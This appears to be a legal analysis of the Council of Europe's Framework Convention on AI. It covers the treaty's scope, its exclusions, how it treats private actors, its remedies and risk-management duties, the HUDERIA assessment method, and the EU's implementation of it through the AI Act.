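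The Council of Europe's examples of activities within an AI system's lifecycle are planning and design, data collection and processing, development, testing, supply, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. The list is open-ended because the stages vary with the technology and may start again when a developer changes a system substantially. Few activities involving an AI system would therefore fall outside its lifecycle.

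The treaty covers only AI activities with "the potential to interfere with" human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Nobody has to show that harm has occurred. A system that predicts when a factory machine will need new parts would normally fall outside the treaty.

Each party must assess the risks of AI uses itself, because the treaty does not list sensitive uses and the negotiators dropped the zero draft's risk levels early on. The party's measures must then reflect how severe and how likely the harm is. The Council of Europe's examples of uses that could affect people's rights include welfare payments, credit decisions, recruitment, policing, border control and targeted advertising.

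Stoyanova argues that the lack of risk categories does not make the treaty weaker than the AI Act. Under the Act, a system used in a sensitive area such as asylum can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The treaty has no such exception, although its obligations are much less specific than the Act's.

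### Public authorities and private actors

Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". The Council of Europe interprets "public authority" as any public-law body at any level, from a town council to a supranational organisation, which would include the EU's institutions. The term also covers private persons when they exercise official powers. A company that runs a service under contract with a public authority counts as acting on its behalf, so a government cannot avoid the treaty by outsourcing.

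Stoyanova traces this rule to general international law on state responsibility. A state is responsible for bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and for private parties acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. She notes that governments may disagree about what counts as a public power. For example, a private clinic that treats some patients at public expense might count as acting for the state in one country but not in another.

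For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's object and purpose. According to the Council of Europe, a party must have measures in place, not just acknowledge the risks, but these measures can be administrative or even voluntary. The treaty does not bind companies directly, so a recruitment firm or social media platform would have new duties only if a government imposed them.

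Each party must submit a declaration, when it signs or ratifies, choosing one of two ways to meet this obligation:

- It can apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. These chapters contain the treaty's general obligations, its principles, and its rules on remedies, risk management and implementation.
- It can take "other appropriate measures".

Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, since both leave governments free to choose their legal tools. The main difference may be how easily other parties can judge a government's performance. If it has promised to apply Chapters II to VI, they can check whether people harmed by a company's AI system have an effective remedy, as Chapter IV requires. But they can judge a government that has promised other measures only against the treaty's general aims.

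A party may amend its declaration at any time. The negotiators expected parties that chose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolved, but Article 3 also allows a party to switch from full application to other measures. That party would still have to address the risks and could not use the switch to limit its other international human rights obligations.

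### The declarations by Norway, Ukraine and the EU

In October 2026, the Dutch treaty register Verdragenbank listed 21 signatories and three declarations on private actors. The other 18 signatories do not have to make a declaration until they ratify.

| Party | Date and occasion | Approach to private actors | Laws or measures named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024, signature | Apply Chapters II to VI | None |
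| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, signature | Take other appropriate measures | None |
| EU | 15 May 2026, ratification | Apply Chapters II to VI | The AI Act; other EU law may also contribute |

Norway made the broadest commitment, in a single sentence that does not limit which private actors or activities it covers. Ukraine largely repeated the treaty's wording, so companies there cannot tell from its declaration what they will have to do. Neither country had ratified the treaty by October 2026.

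The EU chose the same option as Norway but tied it to the AI Act. It will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, "through the implementation of" the Act. This is more informative than Norway's declaration, because anyone can look up the Act's requirements, but the commitment may also be narrower. If the Act imposes no relevant duty on a private use that the chapters would cover, it is unclear whether the EU must fill the gap. The promise to apply the chapters suggests that it must, but the reference to the Act suggests that the EU considers its existing law sufficient. How much this ambiguity matters depends on how much the AI Act covers.

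The right to amend declarations also makes it easier to weaken the AI Act without breaching the treaty. If the EU wanted to relax the Act's rules for companies, it could first switch to "other appropriate measures". It would then only have to show that the remaining rules addressed the risks in line with the treaty's purpose.

### National security, defence and research

The treaty has three exclusions, and each works differently.

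**National security.** A party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may choose to. The exemption applies to contractors as well as government agencies, on the understanding that the activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions. According to the Council of Europe, any interference with human rights must therefore have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The exemption applies only as far as an activity concerns national security, so the treaty still covers ordinary police work. It also covers "dual use" systems, which have both security and other uses, when someone intends to use them for other purposes.

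National defence matters "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. Parties cannot opt out of this exclusion, and the article attaches no conditions to it. The negotiators took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's remit. The explanatory report notes that other international law still applies to military AI.

**Research and development.** The treaty does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A university team that trains a face recognition model in its laboratory, using pictures of consenting volunteers, would probably be exempt. If the team tried the model on passengers at a railway station, it would probably lose the exemption. The treaty's provisions on safe innovation and on sharing information about risks apply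 even to exempt research. Once a system is available for use, it must in principle comply with the treaty, including in its design.

### Three examples

The treaty applies in full when a welfare office uses an AI system to score benefit claims for possible fraud, whatever the country said about private actors in its declaration. The scoring tool is an AI system if it learned from earlier cases which claims look suspicious, but probably not if it only adds up points that officials assigned to each answer. Operating the tool is part of its lifecycle, and a wrong score could lead to discrimination or the loss of income that a family needs. The office is a public authority, and it would remain responsible if it hired a company to run the tool. Checking benefit claims does not normally concern national security or defence, and the research exclusion would not exempt a trial on real claimants if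 a high score could delay their payments.

**A private firm ranks job applicants.** The firm's AI system infers from CVs which candidates are likely to suit a post, and could discriminate by sex or ethnic origin. No exclusion applies once the firm is using it. Because the firm is recruiting for itself, how the treaty applies depends on the country's declaration. Norway would have to apply Chapters II to VI to the firm. Ukraine would have to address the risk but could choose other means. The EU would rely on the AI Act, which treats recruitment tools as high-risk. If the firm ranked applicants for a government ministry under contract, the treaty would apply directly in all three cases because the firm would be acting for a public authority.

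The national security exemption would apply to an intelligence agency that uses an AI system to search intercepted messages for terrorist plots. Without the exemption, the treaty would cover this use because the agency is a public authority and the system affects privacy. The agency's government need not apply the treaty to the system, even if a private contractor operates it, but other human rights law still governs the surveillance. The treaty would apply if the agency lent the system to police investigating ordinary burglaries, while the defence exclusion would apply if the armed forces used it to plan military operations.

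### How the compromise on private actors came about

The zero draft covered public and private actors alike and defined terms such as "AI provider" and "AI user", which allowed it to regulate companies directly. The negotiators had removed this approach by July 2023, according to Stoyanova. The draft published in December 2023 contained three competing options:

- Option A covered all relevant AI activities, without distinguishing between public and private actors.
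- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and bodies acting for them, and required parties to take "appropriate steps" on private ones.
- Option C covered both sectors but required parties to address private-sector risks only "progressively".

The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. Drawing on interviews, Hoxtell (2025) explains in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that Congress was still debating how to regulate AI and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. Its executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position.

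The United States and its allies wanted an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover other private companies only in countries that chose to include them. The EU wanted an "opt-out", under which the treaty would cover these companies unless a country exempted them. The talks reached a stalemate at a meeting on 23–26 January 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies.

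The drafting group, which was open only to potential parties, produced the compromise at the last stage of the talks. The full negotiating committee approved the text at its meeting of 11–14 March (Council of Europe, *10th Plenary Meeting*, 2024). Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian who had followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, complained that the plenary had no meaningful discussion of it. In her report for the Assembly's legal affairs committee, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she called the result a system "à la carte".

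Hoxtell describes the outcome as a victory for the opt-in model, although the Commission secured the requirement that each party declare its approach. The description fits Chapters II to VI, which a party applies to private actors only if it chooses to, but not the duty to address private-sector risks, from which no party can opt out.

### Is the private-sector rule too weak?

Shortly before the final meeting, civil society organisations wrote an open letter urging the negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally. They argued that leaving companies out would give those companies "a blank check". The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, said afterwards that treating the private sector differently created "an important protection gap". Both pointed out that private companies develop and use many of the AI systems that affect people's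 rights.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), whose staff had been part of the EU delegation, warned that the draft could prove "a missed opportunity". In its statement of 11 March, the EDPS (2024) argued that limiting the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them would contradict the Committee of Ministers' instructions, which called for an instrument "of a transversal character". The final text partly resolves this objection by requiring every party to address private actors, but it doesn't resolve the EDPS's other concern, that such general provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently.

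The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe objected after the negotiators had agreed the text. In its opinion of 18 April 2024, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence*, it called the separate approach to companies "a significant loophole" and urged all Council of Europe member states to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors when they ratified. Norway had promised to do so by October 2026, while Ukraine had chosen the other option.

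In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, the lawyers Babická and Giacomin also complain that neither the treaty nor its explanatory report makes clear what "other appropriate measures" are. The explanatory report mentions administrative and voluntary measures, but these categories are so broad that a government could cite almost any AI policy.

Supporters of the compromise reply that a stricter treaty would have lost countries outside Europe. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* also links the compromise to the need to keep Canada, Japan and the United States involved. Even Ævarsdóttir accepted that a global treaty needed flexible wording. The threats not to sign show that the treaty could have lost several important signatories if it had applied to every company without an opt-out.

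The EU's opt-out, like the compromise, would have let the United States exempt its companies. In a letter to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, civil society groups argued that Washington should seek an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards. According to Hoxtell, the compromise spared the United States the political inconvenience of openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, because the treaty would still have covered companies by default.

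By October 2026 the concession had brought signatures but no ratifications from outside Europe. Hoxtell thought the US was highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. In *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, Javadi sees the private-sector "get-out clause" and the security exemption as signs that later UN talks on AI may not produce a binding treaty.

A second reply is that human rights law already requires governments to protect people from abuses by companies. In Europe this duty comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova argues that the AI treaty can be read as imposing a similar one. But the Parliamentary Assembly used the same duty to argue against the compromise. If governments must already protect people from companies, it reasoned, there was no reason for the treaty to treat companies differently. The reply is also weaker outside Europe.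 The United States, Canada and Japan are not parties to the European Convention, so people there cannot take a case against their government to its court in Strasbourg.

### The dispute over security, defence and research

According to Hoxtell, US officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, so the argument about non-European participation does not explain why the subject was exempted. The officials reasoned that governments with poor human rights records could then join only by accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate from the member states to include national security, and the United States eventually gave way. Babická and Giacomin add that the Commission lobbied to exclude systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, in line with the AI Act.

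Ævarsdóttir was willing to compromise on companies but not on a full exemption for national security. She pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights applies to security services and allows governments to restrict some rights when necessary. The Assembly proposed a similar approach for the AI treaty, which would have let governments restrict its application where AI activities were "necessary" to protect national security or defence, and would have removed the separate defence exclusion. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty without either change.

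Defenders of the exemptions can again point to existing human rights law. Babická and Giacomin agree that this law still applies to security and defence, but they fear that governments will use the exemptions to avoid it. A person under surveillance may still be able to bring a human rights case, but because of the exemptions, the treaty does not require the agency to assess the risks of its AI system beforehand. Ævarsdóttir noted that governments must report on how they deal with private actors, but not on their use of the security exemption.

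The research exclusion caused less conflict. Civil society groups wanted the treaty to cover the whole lifecycle, and some called for human rights assessments at the design stage. Governments generally resisted because they feared that detailed rules would stifle innovation, so there is little sign that the exclusion was a concession to non-European states in particular. Babická and Giacomin object that the exclusion prevents an early check on whether a technology respects human rights. The duty to comply once a system is available partly addresses this objection, but by then its developers may have spent years building it around data or design choices that are expensive to change.

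## What the treaty requires of its parties

Chapters II to VI set goals for each party's rules on AI and leave most of the details to its government. They are most specific about remedies and risk management, and least specific about human rights and dignity. The duties fall on states, so a person harmed by an AI system depends on the laws and procedures her government has in place.

### Why existing law may be enough

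Under most of the articles, each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures for a stated purpose. "Shall" makes the duty binding, while "maintain" lets a party rely on measures it already has. For example, a country whose equality law bans discrimination in recruitment by any method may not need a separate law on AI recruitment tools.

In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe writes that existing and new measures "may be equally sufficient". Governments can use legislation, court decisions, guidance, internal procedures and agreements with industry, among other measures. Administrative measures can satisfy any duty to adopt or maintain "measures". The negotiators wanted this flexibility because legal systems differ and because people use AI in so many settings.

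Article 1(2) calls for "appropriate" measures that "give effect" to the treaty, and according to the explanatory report, each party is expected to check that its existing human rights rules remain effective as AI develops. An equality law might fail this test if it required a rejected job applicant to prove how a recruitment system had ranked her when only the employer and its supplier could find out.

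### "Ensure", "seek to ensure" and weaker wording

The strength of the duties varies from article to article, as the operative words in the treaty text show.

| Subject | Article | What each party must do |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 4 | Adopt or maintain measures "to ensure" that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 5 | Adopt or maintain measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, and that "seek to protect" democratic processes |
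| Dignity and autonomy | 7 | Adopt or maintain measures "to respect" them |
| Transparency and oversight, accountability, privacy | 8, 9, 11 | Adopt or maintain measures "to ensure" them |
| Equality | 10 | Adopt or maintain measures "with a view to ensuring" respect for equality, and others "aimed at overcoming inequalities" |
| Reliability | 12 | Take measures "to promote" it, "as appropriate" |
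| Safe innovation | 13 | No firm duty: each party "is called upon to enable" supervised testing |
| Remedies | 14 | Adopt or maintain measures "to ensure" effective remedies, as far as its international obligations require them and consistently with its domestic legal system |
| Procedural safeguards | 15 | "Ensure" safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights; "seek to ensure" that people know when they are interacting with AI |
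| Risk management | 16 | Adopt or maintain measures to identify and reduce risks; "assess the need" for bans |
| Implementation | 17–20 | Apply the treaty without discrimination; "take due account" of the needs of children and people with disabilities; "seek to ensure" public consultation; "encourage and promote" digital skills |

A duty to "ensure" something requires a party to achieve the outcome. Under Article 8, a party with no transparency requirements for AI in its welfare system would probably be in breach even if ministers had tried to introduce some. A duty to "seek to ensure" something requires only a genuine effort, so a government that took sensible precautions against election deepfakes would not breach Article 5 merely because one spread widely.

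The explanatory report calls the duty in Article 4 "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". Stoyanova finds this confusing, because human rights law does not hold a state responsible for every harm that occurs. Responsibility also depends on whether the authorities knew or should have known of the risk, could have prevented the harm, and could reasonably have been expected to act. A party can therefore comply with a duty to "ensure" respect for human rights even if some people are harmed.

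Parties must implement the principles in Chapter III "in a manner appropriate to" their legal systems, and Articles 14 and 18 contain similar references to domestic law. According to the explanatory report, these references do not excuse a party from its international obligations and matter only where domestic law protects people better than international law does. The ordinary meaning of Article 14 gives parties more freedom than that, since it at least lets them choose the kind of remedy, such as an ombudsman instead of a court.

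### The general duties and the seven principles

Chapter II contains the two broadest duties. Article 4 relies on each party's existing human rights obligations under international and domestic law. Article 5 protects institutions as well as individuals, and mentions the separation of powers, judicial independence, access to justice and fair access to public debate.

Chapter III then lists seven principles, which the negotiators kept general so they would suit many technologies. The first is human dignity and individual autonomy. The explanatory report interprets it to mean that AI activities should not reduce people to "mere data points" and that people should have control over how AI affects their lives. CAHAI's 2020 feasibility study went further, proposing that people should in principle be able to refuse to deal with an AI system. The treaty contains no such right, though Stoyanova thinks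 courts could derive one from human rights law in some contexts, using the dignity and autonomy principle as a guide.

Article 8 requires transparency, which includes being able to explain why a system produced a particular result, as far as the technology allows. The explanatory report suggests that in sensitive areas such as healthcare and immigration, an authority could list the factors the system considers. It also accepts that even a system's designers often cannot trace exactly how it reached a result. Under Article 9, some person or organisation must be accountable for harm, for example through civil liability, criminal law or administrative procedures.

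On equality, the explanatory report says bias can come from developers' assumptions, unrepresentative data, a model's design or the way people use it. One example of bias in use is automation bias, in which officials trust a system's output over their own judgement. Article 10 also commits parties to measures against existing inequalities, which Stoyanova connects to structural discrimination. The July 2023 draft only "called upon" parties to take such measures, but the negotiators strengthened the final text so that each party "undertakes" to do so.

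Article 11 protects privacy and personal data, largely through existing law, and does not require any particular data protection system. Article 12 covers reliability, including accuracy and cybersecurity, which governments can promote through technical standards and certification. Stoyanova argues that meeting a standard should not be enough by itself, because people need enough information to challenge a claim that a system is safe. The last principle, safe innovation, encourages "regulatory sandboxes", in which developers test systems under a regulator's supervision.

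### What a person refused a benefit could do

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. An AI system rates her as probably ineligible, and an official refuses her claim largely because of the rating. The benefits office is a public authority, so the treaty applies in full.

Article 14 requires each party to ensure that relevant information is documented about any AI system with the potential to "significantly affect human rights", and about how the system is used. Each party judges what is significant, but a government would struggle to exclude a system that influences whether families can pay their rent. The party must ensure that the information reaches bodies with a right of access, which might include an auditor or a regulator, and, "where appropriate and applicable", people affected by the system.

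If an AI system made a decision about a person or "substantially informed" it, the information available to that person must be sufficient for them to contest the outcome. Each party may define "substantially informed", but the phrase should cover a decision by an official who relied largely on the system's rating. It less clearly covers a decision by an official who looked at the rating only after reaching a view. A general description of the software would be of little use, but someone who learned that the system had counted the income of a partner who had moved out could correct the mistake. The explanatory report allows exceptions to these duties for security, public order and other important public interests.

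She might not find out that the office had used AI. Article 15(2) covers people who interact with an AI system, such as a chatbot on a government website, but she dealt only with an official. Stoyanova finds no clear duty in Article 14 to tell people that a system was used. Such a duty is arguably implied, since she could hardly contest the decision effectively without knowing that AI had supported it.

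She must be able to contest the decision and, "where relevant and appropriate", the office's use of the system. A challenge to the system could help other claimants if the same fault had affected them. According to the explanatory report, a remedy is effective only if it can directly put the problem right, so a body that could only criticise the office would not be enough. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, which could include an appeal or a hearing, in accordance with existing law. The explanatory report recommends human review, but the treaty does not expressly require it.

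The main guarantee in Article 14 covers only "violations of human rights", and a mistaken refusal is not always a violation. If the office had merely miscalculated her income, she would have to rely on her country's ordinary appeal process. The article would help her more if the system discriminated against single mothers.

Finally, she must have "an effective possibility" to complain to "competent authorities". The treaty does not name them, so depending on the country she might go to a benefits tribunal, a data protection authority, an equality body or an ombudsman. The national body that oversees compliance with the treaty may also accept complaints, but Stoyanova notes that the treaty does not link its provisions on oversight to those on remedies. She cannot bring a claim under the treaty itself to an international court.

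The zero draft of 2022 would have given the claimant an individual right of access to the relevant records, but the negotiators had removed it by July 2023. Stoyanova also criticises the requirement that the effect on human rights be "significant". Human rights law entitles people to a remedy for minor interferences as well as serious ones, although serious ones may call for stronger procedures. A claimant whose case did not meet the "significant" threshold would keep her ordinary human rights remedies, because Article 21 preserves existing rights, but would not get the treaty's guarantees of documentation and information.

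### Risk management, bans and moratoria

Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of a system's intended use and how severe and likely the harm is. They must continue throughout the system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake and require testing before first use and after significant changes.

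In the housing example, the government might require the benefits office to test the system on past claims, compare error rates between groups and repeat both checks after an update. The treaty prescribes none of these steps. A party can sort uses of AI into risk categories by law, make organisations assess their own systems, or do both.

The treaty does not ban any use of AI. Under Article 16(4), a party that considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures". Each party decides whether a use is incompatible and how to respond, but a party that allowed a use it had found incompatible with human rights would probably breach Article 4.

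The explanatory report advises governments to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, and to review any ban in case the risk falls or a remedy becomes available. The stricter zero draft provided for direct bans on some systems, and for full or partial bans on others if no measure could reduce an unacceptable risk.

Article 16(4) of the treaty requires governments to consider prohibitions on AI systems but does not commit them to any. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, overstates this provision by writing that the treaty "recognizes the need to prohibit certain AI systems". Rotenberg heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy and research network, and took part in drafting the treaty.

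### HUDERIA, the optional method for assessing risk

The Council of Europe has published a method, called HUDERIA, that governments and companies can use to judge how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal for CAHAI.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four elements, which users may reorder or apply only in part.

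The office would normally begin with a context-based risk analysis, or COBRA, which has four steps:

1. Preliminary scoping. The office describes the system's purpose, its data, the degree of human involvement and the people it may affect.
2. Analysis of risk factors. It looks for conditions that make harm more likely in the area where it will use the system, in the system's design and development, and in its deployment. These might include a history of discrimination in housing, unrepresentative training data and poorly trained staff.
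3. Mapping of potential impacts. It makes a first estimate of each possible harm's scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability.
4. Triage. It decides how much further work the risks justify, and whether to build or use the system at all. The method's "zero questions" include whether an existing process would solve the problem better and whether the available data are good enough.

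The process can end at triage if a system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights or if the office decides to abandon it. For the housing system, the process would probably continue, because a wrong refusal could cause a family to lose its home.

The second element is stakeholder engagement. The office identifies the groups most at risk, considers which viewpoints its team lacks, sets objectives, chooses a consultation method and carries it out. A team with no experience of claiming benefits might interview claimants and tenants' advisers. Those interviewed could point out that people with irregular earnings often have gaps in their records, which the system might mistake for undeclared income.

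The office then carries out the full risk and impact assessment. It examines how each harm could occur, looks for any it missed, and reassesses the four variables. Under the method, users consider particular groups separately, such as people on low incomes, who may be especially exposed to a system that allocates public benefits. The harm from a late payment might be reversible for someone with savings but not for someone evicted in the meantime.

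The last element is a mitigation plan, in which avoiding harm takes priority over reducing it, restoring the person's position or paying compensation. The office could avoid some wrongful refusals by using the system only to approve claims, and reduce others by requiring an official to check the evidence behind every low rating. The plan also assigns responsibilities and, where appropriate, explains how people can obtain a remedy. The office then repeats the review during the system's life, because changes in benefit rules or rents could make old training data misleading.

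HUDERIA is not legally binding. The Council of Europe says it is neither an aid to interpreting the treaty nor a means of implementing it, and that its supporting materials do not set minimum standards. A party may use another method or design its own, provided it meets the requirements of Article 16. HUDERIA's value therefore depends on whether organisations choose to use it and act on what they find. An office could complete every step and still give too little weight to a serious risk, because HUDERIA has no set rule for combining the four variables.

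The method is also unfinished. The CAI adopted the general methodology in November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers approved it in February 2025. That June, the Council of Europe launched a HUDERIA Academy and Platform to help put it into practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment* (2025). The CAI adopted detailed resources for the COBRA stage at its final meeting on 3–5 November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025).

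The COBRA resources are optional, whether they were formally approved or only noted. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), a notice of 25 February 2026, announced that the Committee of Ministers had "approved" them, but the formal decision of the same day records only that the ministers' deputies "took note" of them.

The combined edition of April 2026 left the new Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) to develop tools for stakeholder engagement and guidance on roles and responsibilities during the year. The committee first met on 15–17 April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* reports that participants at a second Platform event also discussed an online tool and a study of what private companies need.

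### Do the duties change anything?

According to the explanatory report, the treaty is meant to help parties apply their existing obligations to AI, not to create new human rights. The report's comments on remedies also refer to "specific new obligations", which is compatible with that aim. For example, a benefit claimant gains no new right to housing support, but her government must ensure that there are records of the system that helped refuse it.

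The explanatory report includes a statement that it is not authoritative. Stoyanova argues that it is still relevant under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for interpreting treaties, because states negotiated and adopted the report together with the text. There are also few alternatives, since the CAI's secretariat told her that the negotiating records were not public when she asked for them in April 2025. A court could consult the report but would have to start with the treaty's own words.

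Critics doubt that such general duties can be enforced. Stoyanova thinks Article 4 adds little to governments' existing obligations. The feasibility study had identified the vagueness of those obligations as a gap for the treaty to fill. A more specific treaty might have stated, for example, that the right to a fair trial includes a right to challenge evidence obtained with an AI system. The zero draft would have required public authorities to have a legal basis for using AI and to consider beforehand whether its use was necessary and proportionate, but neither requirement survived as a specific rule.

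The treaty is general, and its negotiators assumed that governments would interpret it using existing human rights law. Stoyanova doubts that this law can yet supply the missing detail. When she wrote in 2025, the European Court of Human Rights had not ruled on harm caused by an AI system, and its closest cases concerned mass surveillance, data retention and facial recognition.

Stoyanova nevertheless denies that abstract duties must be weak. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and she expects the AI treaty's principles to help it develop more specific standards. She cites the legal scholar Jacques Ziller, who also considers this use likely. A claimant who argued in Strasbourg that an unexplained refusal had violated her rights could cite Article 14 of the AI treaty as evidence of what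 governments consider a fair procedure. Claimants can bring such cases only against members of the Council of Europe. Amoroso's argument about human oversight relies on a similar link between the treaty and human rights law.

Rotenberg quotes the US State Department, which called the treaty a "powerful affirmation of the relevance of existing human rights obligations to AI activities". Such an affirmation makes it harder for a government to argue that automated decisions fall outside human rights law, but it does not settle what that law requires in a particular case. Rotenberg describes implementation and enforcement as the next critical steps.

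Defenders can also point out that a framework treaty is meant to be a beginning. CAHAI's feasibility study gave three reasons for choosing one: detailed rules might be premature, more states would be willing to join, and rigid rules could hold back innovation. The preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. The Council of Europe has already extended its 1981 data protection convention, with a 2018 protocol that gave people the right to have their views considered in significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But that protocol came 37 years after the convention, and a stronger AI instrument would require governments to agree on matters they left out in 2024.

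The criticism is more convincing for Articles 4 and 7, which would rarely require an official to act differently, than for Articles 14 and 16. A government that let its benefits office use such a system without keeping records, monitoring for harm or accepting complaints would be breaching duties that another party could identify. Its best defence would be that the system did not affect human rights "significantly", a word the treaty leaves each government to interpret.

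## How the EU applies the treaty through the AI Act

The EU relies on existing laws to carry out the treaty and did not write a new one for it. The Council of the European Union, in Article 3 of its decision concluding the treaty, provides for implementation "exclusively through" the AI Act "and other relevant Union acquis, where applicable". The acquis is the existing body of EU law. The decision's preamble lists the most relevant parts: the GDPR, two equality directives, the Digital Services Act (which regulates online platforms), and EU law on political advertising, product safety and product liability.

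Whether the EU complies with the treaty will therefore depend on what these laws cover and when they apply. In July 2026, two months after ratifying, the EU postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What "exclusively" means for governments and courts

The member states are not parties to the treaty, but it will bind them under EU law once it is in force, because the TFEU makes the EU's international agreements binding on member states as well as EU institutions. Article 3 of the decision means that they should fulfil the treaty by applying EU law, not by passing national laws to implement it. A separate national law on recruitment software, for instance, could conflict with the AI Act, which mostly harmonises national law fully. Where it does, governments may not weaken the EU's rules or add to them unless the Act permits it.

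The Act leaves governments to set penalties and appoint market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether AI systems comply with it. According to *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, anyone who suspects a breach may complain to such an authority. The Act also allows governments to give workers stronger protection and to further restrict police use of facial recognition. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that public bodies' duty to assess effects on fundamental rights is also only a minimum, so a government could require a more rigorous assessment.

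The clause does not change the EU's obligations to the treaty's other parties. If EU law failed to meet one of those obligations, the EU could not justify the failure by citing its own decision about which laws to use.

A person harmed by an AI system would probably not win a case on the treaty alone. The EU's Court of Justice treats the EU's international agreements as part of EU law once they are in force, and ranks them above ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. But people can rely on an agreement directly only where it imposes a clear and precise obligation that does not depend on further measures. Most of the treaty's duties do depend on further measures. Article 14, for example, requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures" on remedies. The "exclusively" clause also supports this conclusion, although the decision, unlike Council decisions on some trade agreements, does not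 expressly rule out direct reliance.

The treaty could still influence a case indirectly. In 2011 the Court considered whether a Slovak environmental group could use the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights, to challenge decisions affecting brown bears and other protected species. It held that the relevant clause had no direct effect, but that the national court had to interpret its procedural rules, as far as possible, so that the group could bring its challenge. Similarly, a benefit claimant could ask a court to interpret the AI Act's right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions in line with Article 14 of the AI treaty, which requires that people receive enough information to contest a decision.

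### How the treaty's duties correspond to EU law

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, such as a benefits office, uses a system in its work. Annex III to the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, decisions on public benefits, policing and border control. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk.

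The table matches the treaty's main duties to EU law. For high-risk systems, it gives the dates for Annex III uses under the digital omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the omnibus kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates.

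| Treaty duty | Main EU provisions | What they cover | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risks (Article 16) | AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Assess effects on rights (Article 16) | AI Act, Article 27 | Mainly public bodies that use high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| | GDPR, Article 35 | Any use of personal data likely to pose a high risk to people's rights | Already applies |
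| Document systems and give authorised bodies access (Article 14) | AI Act, Articles 11 and 12 | Technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| | AI Act, Article 77 | Access to documents for equality bodies and similar authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people they are interacting with AI (Article 15) | AI Act, Article 50(1) | Chatbots and similar systems, whatever their risk level | 2 August 2026 |
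| Identify AI-generated content (Article 8) | AI Act, Article 50(2) and (4) | Machine-readable marking by providers; disclosure of deepfakes by deployers | 2 August 2026; marking by older systems, 2 December 2026 |
| Allow complaints (Article 14) | AI Act, Article 85; GDPR, Article 77 | Suspected breaches of either law | 2 August 2026; GDPR already applies |
| Let people contest decisions (Article 14) | AI Act, Article 86 | Explanations of decisions based on most Annex III systems | 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect until later |
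| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Access to personal data; safeguards for solely automated decisions | Already apply |
| Consider bans (Article 16) | AI Act, Article 5 | Listed practices, such as certain social scoring | 2 February 2025; two further bans, 2 December 2026 |
| Protect privacy (Article 11) | GDPR; Directive (EU) 2016/680 for the police | Use of personal data | Already apply |
| Respect equality (Article 10) | Directives 2000/43/EC and 2000/78/EC | Discrimination on specified grounds in specified areas | Already apply |
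| | AI Act, Article 10 | Checks for bias in the data behind high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

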